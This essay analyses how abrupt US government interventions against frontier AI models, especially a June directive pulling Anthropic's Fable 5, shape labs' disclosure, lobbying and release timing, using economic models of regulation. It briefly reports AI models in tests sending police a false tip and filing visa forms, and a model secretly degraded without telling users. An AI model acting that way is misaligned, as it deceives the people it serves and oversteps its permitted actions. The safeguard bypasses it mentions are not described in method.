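Or a lab could publish less of the research and incident reporting that goes beyond the system card. Outsiders would notice if a major model came out without a card, but they are unlikely to notice that a study went unpublished. On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how much of the company's research its own models now do. After the directive, the Center for AI Safety suggested that a government willing to block models for their hacking abilities could also forbid labs to fully automate AI development. A lab that thinks this could happen has a reason not to publish its next figures on automation.

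Finally, a lab could use a model internally for longer before announcing it. During that time, outsiders may not know that the model exists or what it did in tests. This would hide more than any of the other methods, but it wouldn't rule out government restrictions. The June directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so officials who know about an internal model can try to restrict that too.

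### What set off the June directive

The directive counts against the premise that disclosure triggers intervention. By 9 June Anthropic had published its warning that no safeguards were perfect and its account of what UK AISI had managed to do. There is no public sign that either prompted officials to act. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the launch. Axios also reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the day before the directive with concerns that the models' safeguards could fail.

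Another company's report triggered the intervention, so the episode is evidence about p0 in the inequality, the chance of intervention when the lab itself discloses nothing. Amazon's researchers could have found the same bypass if Anthropic had disclosed nothing in its system card. If anything, a lab that learned in June how easily outsiders can prompt the government to intervene should now expect less protection from silence.

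Sacks gave a different account of the cause. He wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that officials then reluctantly imposed the controls. If he is right, officials were punishing a refusal, and the lesson for other labs is to comply quickly and argue afterwards. The ninety-minute deadline and the lack of earlier warning make it unclear how much chance Anthropic had to comply.

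Anthropic's candour probably did it some harm, though. An administration official complained to Axios that the company knew someone might get past the safeguards and released the model anyway: "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork." Anthropic's own admission of the risk was evidence that it acted knowingly, whereas a company that had never mentioned the risk could have claimed to be surprised. Bessent might also have taken Jassy's call more calmly if Anthropic had not spent the spring describing how dangerous Mythos was. Both points are evidence that p1 is higher than p0, but not of how much higher.

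The GPT-5.6 case fits the premise better in one respect, because officials presumably learned much of what worried them from OpenAI's own previews of the model. But those previews were private, and OpenAI could hardly have expected the same officials to react better to a surprise launch.

### Publish less, or let fewer people in?

If the events of June made labs more secretive, they would have more reason to restrict access to their models than to publish less, since the trouble began with an outsider who had access. But restricting access is difficult. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and takes part in Project Glasswing, so Anthropic could not cut Amazon off without damaging its own business. And once a model is on general sale, any customer can look for ways around its safeguards.

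A lab that kept outside testers away would also have only its own test results to cite when defending its safeguards. When Anthropic defended Fable 5's safeguards, it could cite tests by two governments.

A lab can more easily influence where outsiders take their findings. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible bypasses for the company to review. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant ones. The programme is a form of openness, because it lets more people probe the model, but the company also hopes to hear of problems before a cabinet secretary does.

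Anthropic and other companies are drafting a severity scale that would address the missing criteria. It would score each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily people can find it. If officials accepted such a scale, publishing a low-scoring result would add little to the chance of intervention, so labs would have less reason to hide it. The scale would not reduce the temptation to hide high-scoring results, which is the strongest.

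### What silence costs

A lab that hides things can lose trust, as Anthropic found in the week of the directive. It had designed Fable 5 to give weaker help with developing frontier AI models, without telling users when this happened. AI researchers were furious. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that one of them, Nathan Lambert, called a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" misaligned. On Wednesday evening, a day after the launch, the company switched to a visible restriction. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* credited the company for changing quickly but said this "does not fully address the trust that has been broken".

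This is awkward evidence for the objection, however, because Anthropic had itself said that the restriction would be invisible, so it suffered for a concealment it had disclosed. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that a company could make other hidden changes to a model's answers and never disclose them. A cynical lab might conclude that Anthropic's mistake was to mention the restriction at all.

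A lab that stays silent can also face harsher action later. In October, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had described Claude models sending the police a false tip and filing visa forms during tests, and that the White House now requires disclosure. Such a requirement raises M, because a lab caught hiding an incident has broken a rule as well as embarrassed itself. If M in the example rises from 40 to 80, the left side becomes 29, and the lab publishes even when publishing raises the chance of intervention by 0.25.

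Fear of a drastic order can also discourage concealment. Officials who discover that a lab hid a dangerous result may respond with the kind of order the lab was trying to avoid, in which case M is at least as large as L. If both are 100, the left side is 35, so the lab again publishes at 0.25. As M and L grow together, g hardly matters, and the choice depends mainly on whether q, the chance of being found out, is greater than the added chance of intervention.

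Whether a lab can keep a problem hidden depends on who else can see it. A public model has many users who may rediscover a bypass within days, so hiding one is usually foolish. Only employees can see how an unreleased model behaves inside the company, so a lab is much more likely to keep that quiet, although some employees talk to reporters. Problems that independent testers can see fall in between, because testers can contradict a lab only if they are free to publish. If officials did tell CAISI to stop releasing its evaluations, as the Center for AI Safety and others reported in June, they made it safer for labs to hide what CAISI finds.

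## The view that reversals reward political access

A lab can try to influence the officials who would react to a problem instead of hiding the problem from them. Some critics of the Trump administration's AI policy argue that this influence becomes more valuable when the government changes course without warning, and that labs will put more money and executives' time into getting it. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) set out much of the argument in late May, before the government restricted either Anthropic's or OpenAI's new models. They described federal AI policy as "dependent on whomever the president happened to talk to last".

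### Why influence is worth more without a rule

Companies also lobby over general rules, and they sometimes win. In December 2025, according to the BusinessWorld opinion column *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025), the industry got a defence bill changed to remove a clause that would have made Nvidia put American customers ahead of foreign ones. But a lab that wins a better general rule shares the benefit with its rivals. If lobbying cuts a waiting period from 90 days to 30, every lab can launch sooner, including those that didn't lobby, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Once the rule is in force, a friendly official can't do much for any one company.

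When officials decide case by case, a lab that persuades them keeps the whole benefit for itself, and may gain more if a rival is still waiting for a decision. The lab has to convince only a few people, who can change their minds within hours and do not have to publish their reasons. It also has to persuade them again for its next model, because the earlier decision is not binding.

Labs had received uneven treatment even before June. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, noted that the White House had reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but had not scrutinised as closely OpenAI's similar programme for GPT-5.5, a model almost as capable in tests. Semafor reported that the White House had given OpenAI approval to promote state AI laws, although the president had threatened states that passed unwelcome ones.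 Neither report shows that OpenAI's contacts won it better treatment, but a competitor could still conclude that it needed better contacts.

### Paying to be left alone

Economists had long explained some regulation as a favour to the regulated. An agency that keeps competitors out of an industry lets the firms inside it charge more and earn a "rent", meaning profit above what a competitive market would allow. Ginsburg (1999) recalls in *A New Economic Theory of Regulation* that some economists saw no plausible market failure to justify regulating trucking or airlines. Sidak explains in *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power* that politicians received "votes, contributions, or public accolades" in return for such favours.

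In *Rent extraction and rent creation in the economic theory of regulation* (1987), Fred McChesney argued that politicians can also profit by threatening what firms already have. He distinguished "political rents", the profits that government creates, from "private rents", the returns that firms earn on their own capital. Suppose a firm expects a proposed rule to cost it $100 million. It would pay up to that amount to stop the rule. If a politician drops the proposal in exchange for $5 million, both are better off than if the rule had passed. The firm has paid $5 million to avoid a loss, but the public sees no new rule and may assume that nothing happened.

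The Independent Institute's review of McChesney's later book, *Money for Nothing*, stresses that he meant his model to supplement the older one. He complained that economists had treated politicians as passive brokers between interest groups, when people with that much power would probably act more aggressively.

Frontier labs look like good targets for rent extraction. They have sunk enormous sums into models that lose value within months, so even a short interruption is expensive. An abrupt reversal makes the threat of interruption more believable because it shows that officials will use their powers and that earlier promises don't bind them. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), relaying a Politico report, describes an industry that donated heavily to elect Trump because he promised to leave AI alone. After June those donors knew that they had bought nothing permanent,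 and on McChesney's reasoning they would have to keep paying.

At least one senior official has spoken openly about using the threat. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who fought Anthropic over its contract, said in October that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). Michael is also a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, where he is responsible for the government's relationship with the labs.

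Still, he was asking for cooperation with the government, whereas rent extraction requires politicians to gain something for themselves. There is no public evidence that officials issued the June directive to obtain money or favours. Carrying out such threats has also become politically damaging for the president. Basu (2026), in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, argues that Trump and the industry now depend on each other so much that neither could disown a failure. A president in that position can't keep shutting down leading models to make a point. But a lab that believes a threat has reason to court whoever can carry it out, whatever that person's motives.

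### Lobbying as insurance

A lab can also court officials before anyone threatens it, to protect itself against a later suspension. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model earns $20 million a day. An 18-day suspension, as long as Anthropic's, would cost $360 million. If access to the right officials shortened the suspension by a tenth, that access would be worth $36 million. Anthropic and OpenAI each reported about $3 million of federal lobbying in 2025, so the saving would pay for twelve years of lobbying at that rate.

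The lab has to pay every year, though, and it may never face a suspension. If the chance of one is 10% a year, access is worth an average of $3.6 million a year, barely more than the budget. If the chance is below about 8%, access costs more than it is worth. A reversal matters mainly because it changes a lab's estimate of that chance. A lab that put the chance at 1% in May and 20% in July would value the same access at $360,000 a year in May and $7.2 million a year in July.

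These sums are rough. They count lost revenue rather than lost profit, and some customers presumably kept paying because Anthropic's older models stayed on sale. The $360 million also leaves out damage that outlasts the suspension. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares when the directive arrived. The tenth is the weakest number, because nobody has shown that good contacts shorten a suspension at all. Unlike an insurer, who must pay under a contract, an official has no obligation to help the lab.

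The two calls people cite most often in this argument came from a former presidential adviser and the head of one of the world's largest companies, neither of whom needed a lobbyist to get through.

### The order Trump did not sign

On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. The White House canceled the event about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto adviser in March, had phoned Trump that morning. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, one official said that Sacks had done so "unbeknownst to anybody" and that he "derailed it". Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and, according to Kahn, had reportedly indicated that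 he would not oppose it.

The draft would have let labs voluntarily give the government access to their strongest models for up to 90 days before release. Sacks told Trump that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow down American companies and help China. The draft already contained a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein considered the draft about as mild as a serious response to the risks could be.

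It is less clear who besides Sacks intervened. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had spoken with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and The Washington Post reported that their calls had helped persuade him not to sign. According to Pigman's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026), Musk replied that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg.

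A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, Sacks gave him an argument for something he already wanted to do. But the White House had scheduled a ceremony and invited guests despite that dislike, so something changed in the last day. The call is the best-documented possible cause.

Twelve days later, Trump signed an order with the same title and a 30-day window. Pigman reports that companies had pushed for 14 days, and Chatham House also links the shorter period to lobbying. Sacks praised the new version because it "expressly forbids" a licensing system, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), from the conservative site NewsBusters. The May draft had forbidden one in the same words, so the shorter window is a more likely reason for his support. At $20 million a day, waiting 60 fewer days would be worth up to $1.2 billion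 to a lab that would otherwise have used the full period.

Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a settled process, the White House would improvise under pressure once a threat arrived. The directive to Anthropic came 17 days after their article. Trump had already signed the order by then, but the review framework it called for was still two months away. If he had signed it in May, the framework would have come less than two weeks earlier, too late to help Anthropic in June.

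### The call from Amazon

The other episode is Andy Jassy's conversation with Treasury Secretary Bessent the day before the June directive. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that it came about almost by accident. By their account, Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass its researchers had found. Jassy then mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent directly. He told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other labs.

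Jassy was among several technology leaders who raised concerns about Anthropic's models with the government that week, a source told Reuters, whose report ran in The Straits Times as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing. He took the call because he was leading the response to Mythos and because, as one source put it, he is "trusted by the private sector".

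An independent researcher who had found the same bypass would probably have reported it to Anthropic and waited for an answer. Because of Jassy's position, the finding reached a cabinet secretary within hours, so access clearly had an effect. It is much harder to say that Amazon benefited, since it is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells its models, so the directive presumably cost it money. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that he didn't know Jassy's motive (Schneider, 2026, *Emergency Pod*).

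Other labs could conclude from the call that, to protect themselves, they need officials who will contact them first and believe what they say, because another company's chief executive could start a process that takes their model off the market in a day. McGuire guessed that every other company was now asking "what if this does happen to us?"

### Private contact and public criticism

Access is mostly private, and labs that want to keep it have reason to criticise the government less in public. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing a late June Politico report, reports that industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers for fear of coming under export controls themselves. A policy adviser who works with major labs said the companies seemed to be "walking on eggshells".

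In PYMNTS's account, both named critics of the policy came from outside the labs. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, spoke of a "real need for a formal process", and Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based". A trade group is useful to a nervous company because it can complain for all its members without exposing any of them.

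The industry's public statements could therefore be a misleading guide to its mood. A lab that says nothing publicly may be content, or it may be frightened and contacting the White House every day. The fear could also reduce private contact, since a company that presses officials for answers privately can still annoy them. So Politico's report is good evidence that labs had become cautious about confronting officials, but weaker evidence that they were talking to them more.

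Labs also continued to speak publicly. Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly objected to their treatment in June. At the White House on 29 September, just after signing a voluntary safety accord with Trump, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that AI "has very real risks" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Some in Washington wanted AI leaders to say less. By October, sources close to the White House and Congress were describing them as a growing political liability, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs*. This pressure came from both parties, so fear of the administration can't fully explain it.

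### Did good connections protect anyone?

The best-connected labs did not escape restrictions in June, which suggests that access is worth less than this view holds. OpenAI had to limit its launch even though Sam Altman met senior officials that month. OpenAI and Anthropic had also both favoured the order that Trump dropped in May. Anthropic had connections in Washington too, despite its fight with the Pentagon. A hostile essay, The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, calls the company "a lobbying firm that happens to have a technological branch" and notes that in May it was using Mythos to argue for tighter export controls.

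A defender of the theory can answer that access got OpenAI milder treatment. OpenAI received a request and could still serve a few customers, while Anthropic received an order and had to switch both models off. McGuire saw "deep personal animosity" between the government and Anthropic, and thought OpenAI or Google might never be treated as Anthropic was. But GPT-5.6 was also not yet on sale, so officials had time to negotiate, and nobody had reported a bypass of its safeguards. With two cases and several differences between them, no one can say how much good relations helped.

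Officials say Anthropic's conduct led to the export controls. A senior administration official told Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company's reaction to the concerns had brought them on. Michael, like Sacks before him, said that Anthropic had refused to pull back the model, and that the controls followed within two hours. Anthropic's account is hard to reconcile with this. If the officials are right, a lab would benefit more from hiring engineers who can fix a bypass overnight than from hiring lobbyists.

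The objection is weaker against rent extraction than against the insurance argument, because rent extraction predicts that officials will threaten rich companies with a lot to lose, whether or not they have connections. But no event could count against the view if a spared lab is taken as proof that access works and a punished lab as proof that officials are extracting rents. A fairer test would be whether labs with weak connections got worse terms than well-connected labs with equally capable models, but the events of June didn't allow a clean comparison of that kind.

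### Courting officials while asking for rules

The executives who spoke to Politico said the improvised controls were more damaging than anything Biden had proposed, according to Constantin. Companies with direct access to the White House have reason to want formal rules, even though such rules make that access less useful, because access helps a lab mainly by putting it ahead of its rivals, who are buying access too. If two labs each spend $5 million on influence and their efforts cancel out, both would be better off under a rule that neither could influence, but without one, neither can safely stop spending.

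So a lab can sincerely ask for fixed rules and increase its lobbying in the same month. The request can also be self-interested, since rules may burden smaller competitors more than large ones. McChesney's predecessors studied this kind of rent. Michael suspects a similar motive in AI companies that ask the government to stop them because they might do something dangerous, so that rivals do not get there first.

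The later arrangements have left officials plenty of discretion. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump called the September accord "morally binding" and said he would choose someone to oversee it after consulting the industry. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which it calls CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. If political staff can influence the people who test a model, a lab has reason to court those staff even when it expects its model to pass.

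## The view that reversals make it pay to release later

A lab that can't rely on its contacts in Washington can keep a new model off the market until officials have made up their minds. In late June, with Fable 5 withdrawn and only about 20 customers using GPT-5.6, several people close to the industry said the government was holding back new models. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, the former Biden adviser, as saying that the administration's actions had resulted in "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", which would soon hurt companies' profits. An unnamed AI executive called the arrangements "a de facto European-style licensing regime", according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

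David Sacks, who is on the opposite political side, had given Trump a similar warning in May. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that he also worried a future administration could easily make voluntary vetting compulsory.

Khan and the executive described delays that the government had caused. Economic theory suggests that a lab may also wait when nobody has asked it to, because it can't tell what officials will do and expects to find out soon.

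### The value of waiting for news

Ben Bernanke worked out the reasoning in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) to explain why business investment rises and falls so sharply. A company can't recover the money it spends on building a factory, so if it will soon learn whether the factory is likely to be profitable, it may do better to wait. It loses the early profits, but it can still decide not to build if the news is bad.

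Economists call this gain the option value of waiting. The company holds something like a financial option, a right to buy later with no duty to do so, and gives it up when it commits. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck built a general theory of investment on decisions that firms can't reverse and uncertainty that never quite ends.

Under the rule in Bernanke (1980), the working paper behind the article, a firm should commit itself only if delay would cost more than the chance that the next news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. The rule holds whether the firm enjoys risk or fears it.

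### What a lab can't take back

A model launch is hard to undo mainly because of what other people do in response to it. The launch itself looks easy to reverse compared with building a factory, and Anthropic switched off two models within hours in June. The cost of training doesn't affect the decision about when to release, since the lab has already spent that money and can't recover it by waiting.

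Customers rebuild their software around a new model, and some sign contracts that assume it will stay available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the suspension frustrated customers across the cybersecurity and technology industries just as Anthropic was hoping to offer access to more businesses. A customer that has had to switch models over a weekend will probably be slower to adopt the next one.

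A recall damages the reputation of the whole U.S. AI industry as well as the lab's own. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to the world as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." By waiting, a lab can protect its own reputation for reliability but not the industry's, which a rival's recall would also damage.

Launching a model also makes a recall possible, and if customers find a way past its safeguards, the lab can't take that knowledge back.

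### When waiting pays

The numbers in this example are invented. A lab has a finished model and must choose between launching now and waiting until it knows the government's policy. Waiting costs the lab c.

| | Government has no objection | Government intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | 40 |
| Wait, then launch | 100 − c | 80 − c |

If the government intervenes after launch, the lab is left with 40, because it loses sales, customers and goodwill. If the lab has waited, it can redesign the model to suit officials before anyone depends on it. The redesigned model earns only 80, before subtracting the cost of delay, because a more restricted product sells less well. Fable 5, for instance, came back with a filter that blocked more harmless requests.

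If the chance of intervention is p, launching now is worth 100 − 60p on average, and waiting is worth 100 − 20p − c. Waiting is better when 40p is greater than c, or:

p > c/40

The 40 is the gap between redesigning before launch and facing an intervention after it, which is the size of the mistake in Bernanke's rule.

If delay costs 10, the lab should wait only if it thinks the chance of intervention is above 25%. If a rival is close behind and delay costs 30, the chance has to exceed 75%. If delay costs 40 or more, the lab should not wait, whatever the chance. A reversal changes a launch date only if it pushes a lab's estimate past the threshold. A lab that raises its estimate from 5% to 20% after watching a competitor lose a model will still launch on time if delay costs 10.

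Better prospects alone don't make a lab readier to launch. If an undisturbed launch earned 150 instead of 100, the lab would get the extra 50 whether it launched now or later, so the threshold would stay at c/40. Bernanke showed that only the bad outcomes matter to the decision. In practice, a more valuable model usually also makes delay more expensive, which raises the threshold.

Dean Ball, who wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks delay is very expensive for labs. In an essay excerpted on the blog of the software developer Willison (2026), he argued that they recoup much of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window", he wrote. The Next Web notes that Ball was about to join OpenAI, which gave him an interest in the matter.

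If he is right, forced delays do the harm that Khan described, but frightened labs are also less likely to delay releases voluntarily. The harm that people attribute to waiting is a reason to expect that labs will rarely choose to wait.

The cost of waiting also depends on competitors. If they all wait, the profitable months come later and each lab loses less. But American restrictions don't hold back every competitor, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that they could hand Chinese companies a victory in developing and selling competing models abroad.

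### When no news is coming

The example assumes that a lab can learn the policy by waiting, which was reasonable in late June. Under the 2 June order, a framework was due within 60 days, and The Next Web reported that an OpenAI executive had told Politico the industry expected the framework to replace the crackdown soon. A lab with a model ready in late June could hope to know the rules by August.

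Then the White House finished the framework and kept it private. Fortune (2026) reported that five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable approach". A smaller developer that had not seen the draft and held a model back throughout July would have been hurt by the delay and learned very little.

If waiting has only an even chance of revealing the policy in time, it prevents the mistake half as often, so the chance of intervention needed to justify waiting doubles. With a delay cost of 10, that threshold is now 50%. If the lab has only a one-in-four chance of learning the policy in time, it should never wait.

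In the extreme case, according to Bernanke, uncertainty that nobody expects to shrink soon "does not affect the investment decision". A government that reverses itself every month might therefore cause less waiting than one that does so once and promises rules by the end of the summer. Constant reversals make every launch less valuable, but they give a lab no reason to prefer a later date. Such reversals might do more damage to longer-term projects. Ball doubted that anyone would build $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies that the government approves.

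Labs can also learn from each other's launches. Bernanke illustrates this kind of learning with an urn of marbles. Applied to launches, the share of black marbles is a lab's estimate of the chance of intervention, and each launch adds a marble, which is black if the government steps in. With one black marble in four, the estimate is 25%, and another black one raises it to 40%. With ten in forty, the estimate is also 25%, but another black one raises it only to about 27%. In June labs had almost no past cases to go on, so each could learn a lot by letting a competitor launch first, though none would learn anything if they all held back for that reason.

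Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, modelled a firm that expects a one-time change in tax policy but does not know what it will be. The firm stops investing until it learns the new policy, then carries out its postponed projects in a temporary boom. If labs hold models back for the same reason, several models should appear close together once the rules are clear.

There is some evidence that labs hold back releases in Europe while rules are unclear. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research group GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026. Measured against their US release, 11% were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law.

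The EU and Britain have broadly similar data protection laws, so the text of the law probably doesn't explain the EU's higher rate of delays. GovAI points to slower clarification of the rules and more aggressive enforcement in the EU, so the effects of uncertainty and strictness are hard to separate. Delays became rarer over the years, perhaps because regulators had clarified the rules or because the companies had become more commercial and better at compliance.

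These delays also cost labs relatively little, because a lab that held a model back from Europe could keep selling it in America. But a lab that fears its own government may have to give up its home market while it waits.

### Hurrying to beat a rule

A rule that labs expect may instead encourage them to release earlier, because legislators often exempt products already on sale or give them longer to comply. The EU's AI Act gave general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 two extra years to comply.

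Suppose a lab would earn 100 by launching a model now, but there is a 50% chance that next month the government will impose a safety rule that costs 20 to meet and exempts models already on sale. Waiting until then would cost the lab 10 for the delay and an average of 10 for the rule, leaving 80. The lab would therefore accept up to 20 in damage from launching unprepared this month, and some of that damage might come from cutting safety tests short. The possibility of a safety rule can thus lead a lab to release a model sooner and with less testing.

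The recall of Fable 5 weakened this reason to hurry. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* recounts that the government restricted the model three days after its launch, so being on sale did not protect it. GPT-5.6, which officials restricted before its launch, kept at least a few customers throughout. A lab comparing the two might conclude that officials restrict a model less severely if they act before its launch.

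But a written law can still exempt existing products, and a company can ask a court to enforce the exemption. People also defend products they depend on. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June directive, and the Commerce Department left the company's older models alone. A lab might reasonably think that a model gains very little protection from three days on the market and somewhat more from a year with millions of users. There is no public sign that any lab hurried a launch in 2026 for this reason.

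### Keeping the model for the lab's own research

A lab that postpones a launch can still let its own engineers use the model to write code and run experiments, a practice known as internal deployment. According to the post *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February and had not released it to the public four months later.

This means a lab loses less by waiting, though the difference is smaller than it may seem, because a lab can also use a model in its research after releasing it. Waiting lets the lab keep the model to itself. It can run experiments on chips that would otherwise serve customers, and its competitors can't use the model in their own research or train their models on its answers (distillation).

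In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected these advantages to grow as AI took over the work of AI researchers. They argued that companies might cut back external releases to gain a competitive advantage, and that some of the most advanced systems might only ever be used internally.

In the example, if exclusive use of the model is worth 15 to a lab, the lab's delay cost falls from 30 to 15 and the threshold falls from 75% to 37.5%. A reversal that was previously too mild to change the launch date might then do so. If exclusive use is worth more than 30, the lab will hold the model back even without a threat from the government, so policy will not be the cause of the delay.

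Keeping a model for internal use only partly protects a lab from policy reversals, because the government can still restrict that use, as it did for Anthropic's foreign employees in June. Internal use also brings in no sales to pay for training. A lab can instead release a model without delay and still deny competitors some of the benefit, as Anthropic tried to do when it weakened Fable 5's help with AI development.

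The lab's calculation leaves out what the public loses when a release is delayed. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap between internal and public models gives society less time to understand and react to AI, and concentrates power in the companies that have the best systems. It tentatively recommends delaying public release only if the lab also slows development and internal use. The post concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term.

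Releasing a model later can also delay disclosure. The post points out that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report with risk assessments before they publicly release a frontier model. A lab can put off that report by keeping the model internal.

### Delays on request and delays from fear

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, although it might have staged the launch anyway. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 to comply with an order. It had already chosen to keep the first version of Mythos from the public months before the June directive. None of these is a clear case of a lab waiting because it feared a reversal.

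When officials have asked for a delay, they can end it by clearing the model. A lab that delays out of fear may have no one to clear its model, so it will wait until it learns the rules or until it would lose too much to a competitor by waiting longer. The two kinds of delay can overlap, since a lab may hold back a model because it expects officials to ask it to.

Khan's remark is evidence about requests and orders, and only for the most capable models. Anthropic launched a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the day the Commerce Department lifted its controls. Delays caused by fear are much harder to observe. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) noted that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro had slipped from its promised June launch to July, but gave no cause. Google may have delayed it because of what happened to Anthropic, or it may just have been late, and outsiders can't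 tell which from the missed date. Internal messages that gave policy as the reason would be much better evidence.

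## Two opposing views: intervention makes labs more careful, or competition matters more

Defenders of sudden government intervention hold a deterrence view. They think a government that could act at any time gives labs a reason to test more and to cooperate with officials early, and they hope that a lab that launches a model late has spent the extra weeks testing it. People who hold the competition view think reversals add little, because rivals, investors and the fear of copying already determine what labs publish, whom they lobby and when they release.

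### Making the threat believable

After the directive to Anthropic, no lab could dismiss the threat of intervention. Mowshowitz opposed the directive, but he conceded in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, on his blog thezvi, that it had an upside, possibly a large one. Officials had shown that they would act "even at great economic and political cost" and gone further than almost anything safety advocates had dared to propose.

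Once a lab believes the threat, it has more reason to find a bypass before its competitors do and to show officials its test results before launch. Some safety advocates had wanted more government involvement since the spring. In early May, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed a report that the White House was considering oversight of tests before release. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him calling the move a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate". But Aguirre was welcoming a standing system of oversight, which doesn't imply that he supports sudden interventions.

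Officials maintain that Anthropic brought the directive on itself. A senior White House official told Politico that the directive was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* quotes David Sacks as hoping that the company would fix the safety issue and that Fable 5 would then return to general release.

If these accounts are right, officials tied the penalty to the company's behaviour, as deterrence requires. A person close to Anthropic denied any begging. According to the White House, officials had threatened the company with export controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. That would make the directive less surprising. But the earlier complaint was about who had access to Mythos, so Anthropic could hardly have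 inferred from it what officials would think of Fable 5's safeguards.

### How a threat can lead firms to regulate themselves

The economic theory behind the deterrence view comes from research on pollution. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) asked why companies sometimes cut pollution when no law requires it. In their model, firms first decide how much to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise a political campaign for a compulsory standard, which takes time and money. If the firms have already cut enough, the campaign is no longer worthwhile.

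Suppose a compulsory standard would be worth 30 to consumers and a campaign for it would cost them 20, so they would campaign. If the firms first make voluntary cuts worth 12 to consumers, the standard would add only 18, and a campaign is no longer worthwhile. The firms have avoided a strict standard by adopting a milder one. They discourage consumers from campaigning by making them better off, whereas a company that wants to keep a competitor out of its market usually tries to make entry less profitable.

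Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases as the threat grew. This is evidence that companies respond to a threat before anyone carries it out, although growing membership may also mean that more customers and employees care about pollution, and a firm might want to please them even without the threat of regulation.

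The theory fits AI labs less neatly because the Commerce Department doesn't need a campaign. It can send a letter in an afternoon. If a campaign cost consumers only 2 in the example, the firms would have to make voluntary cuts worth at least 28 out of 30 to prevent it, which is nearly everything the standard would have required. Labs facing a government that can intervene cheaply would similarly have to give officials almost all they want. (Shutting down a leading model does have a political price, so intervention is cheaper than a campaign but not free.)

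### How much care has to achieve

The theory also assumes that the people making the threat notice what firms do. Suppose that taking more care costs a lab k, in staff, testing and lost sales, and that an intervention would cost it L. The care pays for itself only if

(chance of intervention without care − chance with care) × L > k

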